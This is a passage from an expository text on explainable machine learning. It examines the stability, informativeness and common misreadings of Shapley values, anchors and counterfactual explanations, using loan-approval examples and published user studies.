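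The nearest counterfactual can change abruptly even if the classifier is simple. Suppose a bank approves anyone who earns at least £40,000 or has at least £10,000 in savings. Wachter and colleagues measure distance in median absolute deviations, which we assume are £10,000 for income and £5,000 for savings. The table shows two applicants who both earn £35,000.

| Savings | Distance to approval through income | Distance to approval through savings | Nearest counterfactual |
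|---|---|---|---|
| £7,400 | 0.50 | 0.52 | earn £5,000 more |
| £7,600 | 0.50 | 0.48 | save £2,400 more |

An extra £200 in savings changes the advice from earning more to saving more, but the distance to the nearest counterfactual only falls from 0.50 to 0.48. In general, this distance can't change by more than the distance between the two applicants, because the nearest counterfactual for one is also a counterfactual for the other. The recommended feature can still change between very similar applicants. The limit on the distance holds only if the search finds the nearest counterfactual, and many practical methods don't.

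Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Go Linear*, measured how much other kinds of explanation change between similar inputs. For each test case, they took the nearest neighbours with the same predicted class and found the one whose explanation was least similar to the test case's. They repeated this for groups of 1 to 20 neighbours and averaged the similarities. A score of 1 means that every neighbour got the same explanation as the test case, and lower scores mean more variation. The table gives averages over 18 datasets. LORE, another rule-based method, trains a decision tree on artificial inputs near the original.

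| Method | Type of explanation | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | feature attribution | 0.978 |
| SHAP | feature attribution | 0.373 |
| LORE | rule | 0.225 |
| Anchors | rule | 0.221 |

We can't conclude from these scores that Anchors is less stable than SHAP, because the researchers measured similarity differently for attributions and rules. For attributions, they compared the direction of the two lists of values. For rules, they compared the upper and lower limits on each feature, and counted a limit that appeared in only one rule as zero similarity. Two anchors with one condition each, on different features, would therefore score 0, even if both conditions guaranteed the decision for both applicants.

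The classifiers were all ensembles of trees, and the researchers used TreeSHAP, which doesn't sample coalitions. SHAP's low score therefore can't come from random sampling, and the neighbours really did have different Shapley values. Some neighbours may also have been quite different from the test case. The smallest dataset has only 208 cases in two classes, so a group of 20 neighbours includes about a fifth of the cases in a class.

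High robustness isn't necessarily a good sign, because a method that gave every applicant the same explanation would get a perfect score. Piaggesi and colleagues also tested whether differences between explanations matched differences between the classifier's predictions. SHAP did best on this test, while LIME did not do well on it despite its near-perfect robustness.

*Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* reports a test of Anchors with much smaller changes, using 50 copies of an input with slight noise added. On average, Anchors produced 10 different rules for the copies on the COMPAS data, about 7 on a health survey and 14 on data about employees leaving their jobs. Identical copies had already produced 7 rules on COMPAS, so sampling seems to account for most of the variation there. A test that changes the input should therefore also include repeated runs on the original,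 so that variation from the explainer's randomness isn't attributed to the classifier.

### A different model with the same decision

Several models can fit the same data about equally well. In the earlier example, where high income and high savings always go together, the two rules make the same decisions. A bank could replace one rule with the other and every decision would stay the same, but all three of B's explanations could change.

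| Explanation for Applicant B | history AND (income OR savings) | history AND income |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley values for history, income and savings | +4/24, −5/24, −5/24 | +3/24, −9/24, 0 |
| Anchor, with marginal replacement | income not high and savings not high | income not high |
| Nearest counterfactuals | high income; high savings | high income |

If all three methods used only real applicants, B would get the same explanations for both rules. The change is therefore a fault if B only wants to know how the bank's rule treats real people, but not if B wants to know about the rule itself.

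Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, tested how often real models agree on a decision but have different Shapley values. The study used 24 datasets and compared three kinds of boosted trees (including XGBoost), random forests and logistic regression. Average accuracy ranged from 79.2% for logistic regression to 82.7% for XGBoost. For each test case on which all five models predicted the same class, Thackshanaramana computed the rank correlation between the Shapley values of every pair of models, which gave 93,510 comparisons.

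The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the comparisons. In 76.8%, the two models had different sets of top three features, but the sets were completely different in only 8.0%. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. A further experiment added neural networks and a second linear model.

| Pair of models | Average rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
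|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.83 | 6.7% |
| Two tree-based models | 0.72 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.55 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree-based | 0.53 | 40.1% |
| Linear and neural | 0.51 | 46.9% |
| Tree-based and neural | 0.51 | 48.8% |

Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model determines the explanation, and gives a plausible reason. A tree can learn that income matters only for people with a good payment history, but a linear model can't without an interaction term. The features' Shapley values will therefore differ between the two models, and more data won't remove the difference. In line with this, low correlations were much more common for a text dataset with 856 features than for a banknote dataset with four.

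However, two neural networks disagreed almost as often as a linear and a tree-based model did, and a difference in model type can't explain that. Thackshanaramana suggests that neural networks can reach different solutions depending on how training starts, and acknowledges that the theory doesn't cover this.

The strongest evidence for the theory is also weaker than it looks. In a controlled experiment, pairs of XGBoost models that differed only in their random seed had a correlation of 1, while XGBoost and logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.37. But with its default settings, XGBoost uses every training case and every feature for each tree, so changing the seed probably produces the same model. If so, the correlation of 1 doesn't show that retraining has no effect.

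Some of the gap between trees and logistic regression may also come from the explanation methods. Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for logistic regression, and the two can compute different versions of the Shapley value. When LIME explained all the models on five datasets, the gap in average correlation between the two kinds of pairs was only 0.08, compared with 0.26 for SHAP. (LIME fits a linear model to every classifier, which could also make the explanations more alike.)

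Even so, the choice of model can seriously affect an audit. For 200 people in the Adult data, XGBoost and logistic regression made the same income predictions. The top features were typically marital status, relationship and occupation for XGBoost, but education, sex and age for logistic regression. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would be more likely to investigate the logistic regression, although marital status and relationship can also reveal a person's sex.

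If an applicant wants to know why a bank refused them, the right explanation is the one for the model the bank used, even if another model would give a different one. But a researcher who wants to know what predicts default in general should be cautious when equally accurate models give different explanations, because the data don't single out one of them. Thackshanaramana expects counterfactual advice to depend on the type of model too, but didn't test this.

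*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* compared how much explanations disagreed after retraining the same type of model and after drawing new background data. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the two small datasets, and new background data caused more on the two large ones. A bank with tens of thousands of loan records might therefore gain more from a better background sample than from a more stable training procedure.

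### Making explanations more stable

The simplest remedy is to fix the random seed, so the software draws the same sample every time. This makes an explanation reproducible, which is useful if an applicant disputes it. But it doesn't make the explanation more accurate, and it hides how much a different seed would have changed it. It also may not work completely. In the SHAP reruns, the seed set for KernelSHAP's coalitions had no effect when the program sampled only some of them.

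Another remedy is to summarise the background data with *k-means*, which divides the data into clusters and represents each one by its centre. In the same experiments, this greatly reduced the variation between runs. But for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those for the full background in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for random samples of the same size. The explanations were stable because they consistently compared borrowers with the cluster centres, which are a different background from the full data.

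A better approach is to estimate the error and continue sampling until it is small enough. Covert and Lee stop when the largest standard deviation of any feature's estimate is below 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest Shapley values. Because the variance falls predictably, they can also forecast how many coalitions they will need to sample. If the largest standard deviation is 2% of the gap after 1,000 coalitions, they will need about 4,000 in total. They then report a 95% confidence interval for each value.

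The *shapr* package uses a similar rule when it explains many predictions together, but it checks the median error across them, so it can stop while the estimates for up to half of the predictions are still less precise than the target. A lender who has to explain each refusal would need to check the error for each one separately.

These intervals also cover only the error from sampling coalitions. If the background data are a poor sample of the population, the interval can be very narrow around the wrong value. To include the error from choosing background data, we have to repeat the calculation with a new sample. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* recommends reporting each feature's median SHAP value across runs, the range of its values and ranks, and how often it was in the top three. Repeated runs take much more computation. A single run for the 9,000 test cases in Give Me Some Credit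 took about 24 hours on a graphics processor, so five runs would take about five days.

More samples help Anchors choose between rules whose precisions differ slightly. If several rules are equally good, it makes more sense to report them all, or at least to mention that others exist. *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* proposes reading rules off the regions into which a random forest divides the data, instead of testing them on random inputs. Once the forest is trained, no further sampling can make the rules vary, although a new forest could still produce different ones.

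More computation can't settle a disagreement about settings, so an explanation has to include them. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. "Your payment history counted most against you compared with the average applicant" tells A more than the same sentence without the comparison. Likewise, an anchor should include the population used to test it, and a counterfactual should include the distance measure. Reporting the settings also makes explanations easier to audit, which matters because people can manipulate explanations while leaving the predictions almost unchanged.

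An explanation method can also be trained to be stable. Piaggesi and colleagues train a single neural network, ILLUME, to explain all inputs, with a penalty when similar inputs get abruptly different explanations. Its attributions had a robustness score of 0.96 with the penalty and 0.86 without it. However, if the classifier's output changes sharply between similar inputs, a smoother explanation could hide that change from an applicant near the threshold, who needs to know about it.

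When several accurate models are available, we can compare their explanations before choosing a model. Thackshanaramana's *reliability score* for a test case is the average rank correlation between the models' Shapley values. When the score from four models was above 0.7, a fifth model agreed with them 89% of the time, compared with 34% when the score was below 0.5. These thresholds come from the same data used to test them, so they may work less well elsewhere. A bank with only one model can't calculate the score.

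Averaging the explanations would be a mistake if the aim is to explain one bank's decision. For the two loan rules above, B's average Shapley value for savings is −2.5/24, which is wrong for both rules, and one of them doesn't use savings.

Müller and colleagues combine explanations differently. Their method, CFIRE, finds features that often appear together in the explanations of a single model's decisions and uses them to build rules for the whole model. They tested it on 50 equally good models for each of 14 datasets and found suitable rules for nearly all 700 models. But they were testing whether CFIRE works for each model, and the rules could still differ from one model to the next.

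The bank can show several counterfactual explanations, as Wachter and colleagues recommended. Then it no longer matters which of B's two nearest counterfactuals the search found first.

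## What can a reader conclude about the model from an explanation?

When a bank's explanation of a refusal is correct and doesn't change between runs, an auditor or the applicant may also want to use it to work out how the bank's classifier treats other people. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) studied when this is possible in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They started from the conjecture that a classifier must already be simple if every one of its decisions has a useful local explanation. Their 2026 revision, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, has a more cautious title and a more direct definition, which we follow here.

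### Counting the models that remain

Before the bank announces its decision, the reader considers many models possible. The decision rules out the models that would have produced a different decision. The explanation then rules out any remaining models that would have led to a different explanation.

To test whether the explanation helped, we draw some inputs at random and list every combination of predictions that the remaining models could make on them, first given only the decision and then given the explanation as well. The explanation is *informative* if, for some sample size, there is a positive probability that it shortens the list, and uninformative otherwise.

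An explanation can rule out some models and still be uninformative. For example, a reader might learn that a decision tree has no cutoff at exactly £38,412.00. This excludes infinitely many trees, but each of them makes the same predictions on the sample as a remaining tree with a slightly different cutoff. An explanation that only repeats the decision is also uninformative, although it is perfectly faithful to the model.

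The loan classifier can approve or refuse each of the eight files, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The table shows how many remain after an explanation for a reader who initially considers all of them possible.

| What the reader knows | Rules left for Applicant A | Rules left for Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 256 | 256 |
| The refusal | 128 | 128 |
| The refusal and one counterfactual | 64 | 64 |
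| The same, with a guarantee that no approved file is nearer | 8 | 64 |
| The refusal and the anchor, with a precision of 1 | 16 | 64 |
| The refusal and the exact Shapley values | 1 | 1 |

A reader learns the decision on one more file from A's counterfactual, "good history and high income". If the reader also knows that this is the nearest counterfactual, they can conclude that the model refuses the three files that differ from A's in one feature. B's counterfactual changes only one feature, so no other file is nearer, and knowing that it is the nearest adds no information.

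A reader who knows that all eight applicants are equally likely can work out the bank's entire rule from the Shapley values. For instance, among the rules that refuse B, only the bank's gives payment history a value as high as +5/24. So a reader willing to do the calculation can learn more about the rule from the Shapley values than from the anchor or the counterfactual, even though the Shapley values look least like a description of it.

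### Features that can take any value

Most of this information disappears when features are continuous and the classifier can be arbitrarily complicated. On a graph of income and savings, we could shade the area where the bank approves loans. If the reader knows that the border of this area is a straight line, they can work out the whole border from the approved point nearest the applicant, because the border must pass through that point at a right angle to the path from the applicant.

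Now suppose the border between approval and refusal may be jagged, with any number of small regions of approval among the refusals. A counterfactual identifies one approved point, which could be in a tiny region. An anchor defines a rectangle around the applicant in which most people are refused, but small regions of approval can be anywhere inside it. If a counterfactual is guaranteed to be the nearest one, there are no approvals inside the circle that is centred on the applicant and passes through the counterfactual.

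Günther and colleagues proved results that match this picture. They assume continuous features and a population spread over the whole map.

| Explanation | Trees of unlimited depth | Trees of limited depth |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley values | uninformative | informative |
| Anchor with a precision below 1 | uninformative | informative |
| Anchor with a precision of exactly 1 | informative | informative |
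| Counterfactual without a guarantee | uninformative | informative |
| Guaranteed nearest counterfactual | informative | informative |

With two features, the proof for Shapley values uses the fact that they depend only on the average output over the whole map and the outputs along the horizontal and vertical lines through the applicant. A random sample almost certainly misses both lines, because nobody else has exactly the same income or savings as the applicant.

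We can choose any combination of predictions for 100 sampled people and change the model to make them without changing the applicant's Shapley values. We leave the model unchanged on the two lines, draw a tiny box around each person, and give each box the output we chose. Suppose the boxes contain 0.1% of the population in total and outputs lie between 0 and 1. The average output then moves by at most 0.001, and we can cancel this by changing the output by at most 0.01 in some other region that contains 10% of the population. A tree of unlimited depth can represent as many boxes as we need.

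The result also holds for additive models, which add up a separate function of each feature, if those functions can be trees of any depth. This is more surprising, because Shapley values work especially well for additive models, where each one is exactly the feature's own contribution minus its average contribution. But this is the contribution at a single income, and if the function can jump anywhere, the contribution may be quite different at a nearby income.

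A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves. Günther and colleagues construct a sample that uses up all the leaves, so any tree that fits the sample has fixed predictions over most of the map. The tree's average output may then conflict with the model's average output, which a reader can calculate from the Shapley values and the prediction. If it does, the explanation rules out that combination of predictions on the sample.

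An anchor with a precision of 0.95 allows 5% of the people who satisfy it to get the other decision. With continuous features, there are infinitely many places for these exceptions. We can place tiny boxes around any sampled people, treat them as exceptions, and add others elsewhere until the total is exactly 5%. This doesn't work with the eight loan applicants. "Income not high" has a precision of 3/4 for B, so exactly one of the other three low-income files must be approved, which leaves 48 of the 128 rules.

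Sufficiently flexible models, including deep trees and continuous and differentiable functions, can also fit any counterfactual and still make any predictions on a finite sample. A guaranteed nearest counterfactual is informative because a random sample can fall inside the circle around the applicant where the decision stays the same. But the guarantee has to cover changes in every direction. If a search finds only the nearest counterfactual that changes a single feature, the guarantee covers just the lines through the applicant, and the explanation is uninformative again. Several such relaxed definitions gave the same result.

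Adding any finite number of explanations doesn't help either, although anchors can be informative if their rules overlap. Suppose "income below £30,000" applies to 20% of applicants with a precision of 0.99, and "income below £30,000 and savings above £10,000" applies to 4% with a precision of 0.95. In each case, the applicants who satisfy the rule but aren't refused make up 0.2% of all applicants. Everyone who satisfies the longer rule also satisfies the shorter one, so these must be the same people. They all have savings above £10,000, so the bank refuses practically everyone with a low income and savings of £10,000 or less.

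Marginal Shapley values can be uninformative even for simple models if the features depend on one another. Günther and colleagues consider two features that are always equal, so every real case lies on the diagonal of the map. They divide the map into a grid with one output per cell and assume that the reader already knows the average output. An applicant's Shapley values then depend only on their own prediction and on cells that contain no real cases. We can therefore change the predictions for real people elsewhere on the diagonal without changing the explanation. We saw the reverse earlier, when two banks made the same decisions about all real applicants but had different marginal values.

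### Will a higher value help?

Many readers have a narrower question, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise the applicant's score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies such questions for attribution methods with two properties. The attributions must add up to the gap between the prediction and the average, and if the features don't interact, each must get the attribution it would have in a model of its own. Both properties hold for marginal SHAP and for integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's response along a path from a reference input.

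In an example with income as the only feature, an applicant earns £50,000 and has a score of 0.5. A fifth of applicants earn between £40,000 and £60,000, spread evenly over that range.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score as income goes from £40,000 to £60,000 | rises from 0.4 to 0.6 | falls from 0.6 to 0.4 |
| Average score within this range | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average score outside it | 0.25 | 0.25 |
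| Average score overall | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Shapley value of the applicant's income | +0.2 | +0.2 |

Earning more would help the applicant under Model 1 but not under Model 2, yet income has the same Shapley value in both. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist in general. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, some model has both, because we can adjust the model's outputs further from the applicant to produce that attribution.

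Suppose a test uses only the attribution to judge whether a model's score rises or falls. If the test has at least a 70% chance of recognising every model in which the score rises, then there is a model in which the score falls that it has at most a 30% chance of recognising. A reader could do equally well by ignoring the explanation and guessing "rises" 70% of the time.

The theorem assumes that some of the background data lies outside the range of incomes we are asking about, and that the possible models include those that follow separate straight lines beyond that range. Common neural networks are flexible enough to do this. The problem remains even if we limit how steeply the score can change, as long as such models are still possible. The theorem doesn't cover features with only two values, such as those in the loan classifier, and the researchers left conditional Shapley values for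 future work.

The sign of an attribution can mislead a reader on average, not only in the worst case. For one simple family of curves with randomly chosen coefficients, it gave the wrong direction between a quarter and half of the time.

Experiments with ten neural networks trained on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval, tested two uses of attributions on 20 inputs per dataset. One was predicting whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it. The other was identifying the features to which the output was most sensitive. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. LIME and the model's gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

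The experiment on direction is evidence against a common way of reading Shapley values, but it doesn't show that trained networks are as irregular as the theorem allows. In the experiment, an attribution above a cutoff counted as a prediction that raising the feature would help. That rule fails even for a linear model, where an applicant with a below-average income gets a negative Shapley value for income although earning more would raise the score. A reader who also knew the average income could work out the right direction. Gradients did well on tabular data, which suggests that some trained networks are fairly smooth.

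Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing altered inputs directly, which requires access to the classifier that a refused applicant usually lacks. Suppose we want to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% of its range can change the output by more than 1%, assuming the output changes no faster than the feature. For one feature, five random trials detect such an effect with a probability of about 92%. For ten features that may change together, it takes roughly 20,000 trials to exceed 90%, because the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

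*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attributions can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead of individual ones.

Readers can also go wrong by treating an explanation of the model as a description of the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* summarises research showing that SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations all give importance to *suppressor variables*, which have no statistical association with the outcome but help the model use another variable. Suppose a person's regular pay predicts default and overtime doesn't, but the bank records only total pay and overtime. A good model subtracts overtime from total pay. Overtime then correctly gets a non-zero Shapley value, because the model uses it. But a reader would be wrong to conclude that people who work overtime are more likely to default.

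### Possible models and probable models

In these theorems, an explanation is "uninformative" unless it makes some combination of predictions impossible. Making a combination extremely unlikely isn't enough, so the standard for being informative is much stricter than in ordinary speech.

Suppose a bank's model refuses 95% of the people who satisfy an anchor's rule. If we draw ten of them at random, the probability that all ten get loans is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. The definition of an anchor still allows this outcome, because if we draw the ten people first, we can then find a model that approves them all and has a precision of 0.95. But a real bank's model already exists when the next applicant arrives, so the stated precision is a good guide to what will happen if that applicant comes from the population used to measure it. The early tests by Ribeiro and colleagues on real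 cases support this.

A reader's expectations about the model can have a similar effect. Suppose a bank explains a refusal with the counterfactual "an income of £45,000". After reading it, an applicant thinks there is a 90% chance that the bank has a single income cutoff, and a 10% chance that its decisions are so irregular that it would approve applicants with an income of £50,000 only half the time. The applicant should then be 95% confident of getting a loan with an income of £50,000 (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5). The counterfactual is still uninformative by the definition, because the irregular models remain possible.

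Such expectations are more reasonable for some classifiers than for others. Laugel and colleagues found isolated regions where trained models made the other decision, though the searches they tested usually returned counterfactuals outside these regions. The theorems can't be used to work out how often a reader would be misled, because they don't consider how likely each model is.

The positive results also have limitations. Every tree that a computer can store has a finite depth, so a reader who knows a bound on the depth always receives an informative explanation. But the bound can be very large, since combining 100 trees of depth 5 into one equivalent tree can produce a depth of 500. The proof for Shapley values would then rely on a sample large enough to use up 2⁵⁰⁰ leaves. The definition also doesn't measure how much an explanation rules out, only whether it rules out anything.

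### Information to add to an explanation

Günther and colleagues accept that local explanations are useful for exploring and debugging models. If an explanation suggests that a text classifier relies on the word "Posting", a developer can remove the word and see whether the prediction changes, so the explanation only has to suggest what to check. They object mainly to using local explanations for audits, regulation and high-risk decisions, where the reader may have nothing but the explanation.

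For these uses, they propose that developers also disclose how simple or how stable the model is. For example, suppose a bank's scores run from −1 to 1 with an approval threshold of 0, and the bank guarantees that £1,000 more or less income never moves the score by more than 0.1. If the file in a counterfactual explanation scores 0.2, the bank would also approve the same file with an income up to £2,000 lower or higher, so the counterfactual covers a range of incomes instead of a single one.

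Alternatively, the bank could state how much the explanation varies for nearby inputs. Günther and colleagues prove that this helps when the explanation is a gradient. Without such a statement, a gradient can be uninformative even if the score stays extremely close to a straight line, because tiny wiggles can give the score any slope at a single point. Suppose an applicant's score rises by 0.02 per £1,000 of income, and the bank guarantees that this rate changes by at most 0.001 for each £1,000 change in income, up to £5,000 from the applicant's current income. An extra £5,000 must then raise the score by between 0.0875 and 0.1125.

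Such a guarantee is useful only if it is true and reasonably tight, and the applicant can't check it from the explanation. Even with access to the classifier, testing some inputs can reveal a violation but can't prove there are none. The bank would therefore have to derive the guarantee from the model's structure or build the limit in during training.

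## How do people misread the three kinds of explanation?

Even a perfect reasoner can learn only a limited amount about a model from one explanation. Readers also draw conclusions that the explanation doesn't support, often without noticing. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, studied this by interviewing nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. A neural network had given an applicant named Alex a score of 31 on a request for a higher credit limit. The participants saw a SHAP explanation, a counterfactual explanation and a plot of how the score changes with each feature, one at a time. They answered the same four questions about each and described their reasoning.

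None of the explanations gave enough information to answer all four questions. The table shows how many participants answered anyway by relying on an assumption that the explanation didn't justify.

| Question | SHAP | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Which features had the biggest impact on the score? | can be answered | 7 of 9 |
| Did the present value of a feature help or hurt? | can be answered | 4 of 9 |
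| Would a higher value raise or lower the score? | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| What could Alex change to score 50? | 3 of 9 | can be answered |

The participants generally understood what each explanation contained. Nine people are too few to estimate how common each error is, but their accounts show how the errors arise.

### Shapley values as the effects of a change

A Shapley value doesn't measure the effect of changing a feature. Suppose Applicant A reads −5/24 for history, −2/24 for income and −2/24 for savings as how much each improvement would help. History makes up more than half of the total, so A spends two years paying every bill on time. A then has the same file as B, and the bank still refuses. The value for history has risen to +5/24, but the values for income and savings have each fallen to −7/24, even though A's income and savings haven't changed.

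Some readers also think the sign of a Shapley value shows which way to change the feature. One interviewee said of three features with negative Shapley values that "their values were low and we need to increase them". But a feature such as debt can have a negative Shapley value because it is too high.

Sarpong and Commey report that some published research makes a more precise version of this error, claiming that one more unit of a feature would change the prediction by the feature's attribution. This is wrong even for a linear model. If each extra £1,000 of income adds 0.02 to the score, an applicant who earns £10,000 less than average gets a Shapley value of −0.2 for income, ten times the size of the effect of another £1,000. Sarpong and Commey don't estimate how many papers make this mistake.

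Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi also ran an online test with 316 people, in which one possible answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". Participants who saw only a SHAP explanation and a short description of it chose this answer for 28.7% of the questions where it was correct. These questions asked about the direction of an effect, what an applicant should change, and whether the same pattern held for other applicants.

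That figure may overstate how often people misread SHAP. The features had ordinary names, such as the rate of on-time payments, and people can guess that paying on time more often would help. Some participants may have answered from common sense rather than from the Shapley values.

### What the bars stand for

Each bar in a SHAP plot represents a feature's share of the gap between the prediction and the average, but many professionals don't know this. For *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) surveyed 197 data scientists, who saw either SHAP plots or similar plots for a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature. When asked what the score axis showed in explanations of single predictions, 5.6% described it accurately, 16.4% were partly accurate, 23.4% only repeated the axis title, and 54.6% didn't understand it at all. Those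 who got it wrong often thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true classes.

These percentages combine GAM and SHAP users, and the GAM users read their plots more accurately. The question also required a written answer, so some people who wrote only "SHAP value" may have known what it meant.

Kaur and colleagues also found that people treat a plausible plot as evidence that the model is sound. They observed 11 data scientists exploring an income dataset with six planted problems. For example, the researchers had changed the age of 10% of high earners to 38, so the model's predictions jumped at that age. Only four participants noticed anything odd about it. One looked at the jump and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence in their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out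 of 7.

In the survey, about half of the participants saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. They had less confidence in the model than the others, but they were just as confident that the explanations were reasonable, and no more likely to mention suspicions about the data, the model or the software. About two thirds of all participants thought the model was ready for use. Participants with more experience of machine learning read the plots more accurately and were more reluctant to use the model.

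*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) reports two further problems with SHAP plots. The researchers tested 46 people with technical backgrounds, 22 using SHAP and 24 using LIME. A neural network classified Boston homes as low-, medium- or high-priced. In a trial run, people had relied on the feature names instead of the explanations, so the researchers renamed the five features F1 to F5. Participants studied a few explained examples and then answered questions about how the network would classify other homes.

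The SHAP users struggled to find the threshold at which a feature starts to count in favour of a class. SHAP doesn't provide one, because each value applies to only one case. If an income of £30,000 has a SHAP value of −0.2, the SHAP value might become positive at £31,000 or at £60,000. LIME's plots show a range for each feature, but some users were confused when the ranges differed between homes in the same class.

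The other problem was that the scale of SHAP's plot changes from case to case. The plot draws long bars even when every feature contributes little, so a trivial contribution in one plot can look as large as an important one in another. Eight participants said the changing scale had misled them. Readers who compare plots need to compare the numbers rather than the lengths of the bars.

Experts have similar doubts. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require from explanations under EU data protection law, one participant thought SHAP helped people understand the model, while two others thought it might mislead them.

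### The model's reasons as causes in the world

A loan model can use income to predict default even if low income doesn't cause default. Sarpong and Commey note that applied papers still present attributions as evidence of which factors matter most in the world. Researchers would need a separate causal model to support such a claim.

One of Jalali and colleagues' results may reflect a similar confusion. Their prediction test used homes that the network had put in the wrong price class. Fifteen of the 22 SHAP users often chose the correct class instead of the wrong one the network had chosen. The explanations seem to have taught them something about house prices, but not enough about the network.

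Counterfactual explanations may encourage causal readings even more, because people often use "if only" statements to talk about causes. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) tested this with 93 people. Participants had to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group heard nothing about AI. Another learned that an AI system had predicted a salary below £30,000. A third also received counterfactual explanations, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

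The third group recommended the changes more strongly than the other two, but its members didn't consider the features significantly better predictors of salary than the group that saw only the prediction did. So the explanations seem to have affected what people thought would raise Tom's salary, beyond any effect on what they thought was associated with a high salary. The effect was fairly small, and Tešić and Hahn had made up the explanations, but it appeared again in a second experiment with 271 people.

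### An anchor as the only reason

The errors in this part follow from the logic of if-then rules. I don't know of any measurements of how often people make them with anchors, so they may be less common than the errors above.

Applicant A's anchor is "history not good". The software returns only one rule, so A could easily think this was the only reason for the refusal, although A's low income and low savings would also have been enough.

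A reader may also mistake a sufficient condition for a necessary one. B's anchor, "income not high and savings not high", might suggest that the bank approves everyone with a high income or high savings. But three of the five refused applicants don't satisfy this anchor, and the bank refuses them because of their payment history.

With numerical features, this error can create a false threshold. In Ribeiro and colleagues' lending example, the anchor for the prediction "bad loan" is a credit score of 649 or less. A reader might conclude that a score of 650 leads to the prediction "good loan", but the rule doesn't apply to anyone with a score of 650, and 649 may just be the edge of a bin.

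Readers can also misread the word "and" in an anchor. There it narrows the rule, but *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on the interpretation* (2018) points out that "and" can also join two groups, as in "students and pensioners travel free". B's anchor applies to the two applicants who have neither a high income nor high savings. Someone who reads it as "applicants without a high income, and applicants without high savings" would apply it to six of the eight applicants, and the bank approves two of those six. The review predicts that readers who make this mistake will find longer rules more plausible, because each condition seems to widen the rule.

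*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) tested whether people understand the word "and" by asking them to compare two rules, one of which had conditions that could never be true together. Anyone who understood "and" should have preferred the other rule. Researchers could ask readers of anchors similar questions.

Even a careful reader can misunderstand a model if the anchor itself contains an error. Lopardo and colleagues found that the released code included the word "indie" in four of its anchors for a model that didn't use the word.

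### The features in a counterfactual as the ones that matter

B's counterfactuals don't include payment history, because B's history is already good. Suppose the bank tells B that high savings would have led to an approval. B concludes that payment history doesn't matter, saves hard and falls behind on some bills. B now has high savings but a poor history, and the bank refuses again.

In the interviews about Alex's credit limit, seven of the nine participants assumed the features in the counterfactual were the most important for the original score. Four used the direction of the change to infer how a feature had affected that score. One said a feature that needs to increase "must have contributed negatively to the result before". Only one participant assumed the effect would continue in the same direction if the feature changed further.

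A larger study found the same error about importance. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Xuan and two of the other researchers also worked on the interview study, so the two studies aren't fully independent. The participants saw four kinds of explanation of a model that predicts the risk of a disease. For each kind, they judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer", one about something the explanation specified and one about something it left unspecified.

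One counterfactual was that a person's predicted risk would have been low if their glucose level had been 150 and their body mass index (BMI) had been 30. Participants had to judge whether glucose and BMI were the most influential of the seven factors in this person's result. The correct answer was "cannot infer", and only 39% of participants gave it for counterfactual explanations.

Just 53% of participants were right about the information the counterfactuals were supposed to specify. One statement counted as false was that lowering the BMI to 30 would be enough by itself to change the prediction. Applicant A would make the same mistake by reading "good history and high income" as two separate ways to get a loan. But the BMI statement is certainly false only if the counterfactual is the smallest possible change. The researchers described it that way but used FACE, which doesn't guarantee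 the smallest change. Some participants who answered "cannot infer" may therefore have been right.

Participants did better with two other kinds of explanation than with counterfactuals when asked about the information specified. 68% were right about a chart of each feature's overall importance (not SHAP values for one prediction), and 85% were right about a map of the model's decisions. But they were worse at recognising what these explanations did not specify. Xuan, Small and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also easier to misinterpret.

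The scoring alone could produce this pattern. "Cannot infer" was always the wrong answer to questions about specified information and always the right answer to questions about unspecified information. If people choose it more often when an explanation confuses them, a confusing explanation will lower their scores on the first kind of question and raise them on the second. Participants chose it for only 23% of all questions, so it wasn't their default, but they may still have chosen it more often for some explanations than for others.

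Another result doesn't have this problem. With the importance chart, people who wrongly thought they could judge the unspecified statement were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't. The difference wasn't significant for counterfactuals.

Neither study tested whether people think the listed change is the only way to get a different decision, as B might after hearing only about income. Giving B several counterfactuals should help, but B might still assume that the list is complete.

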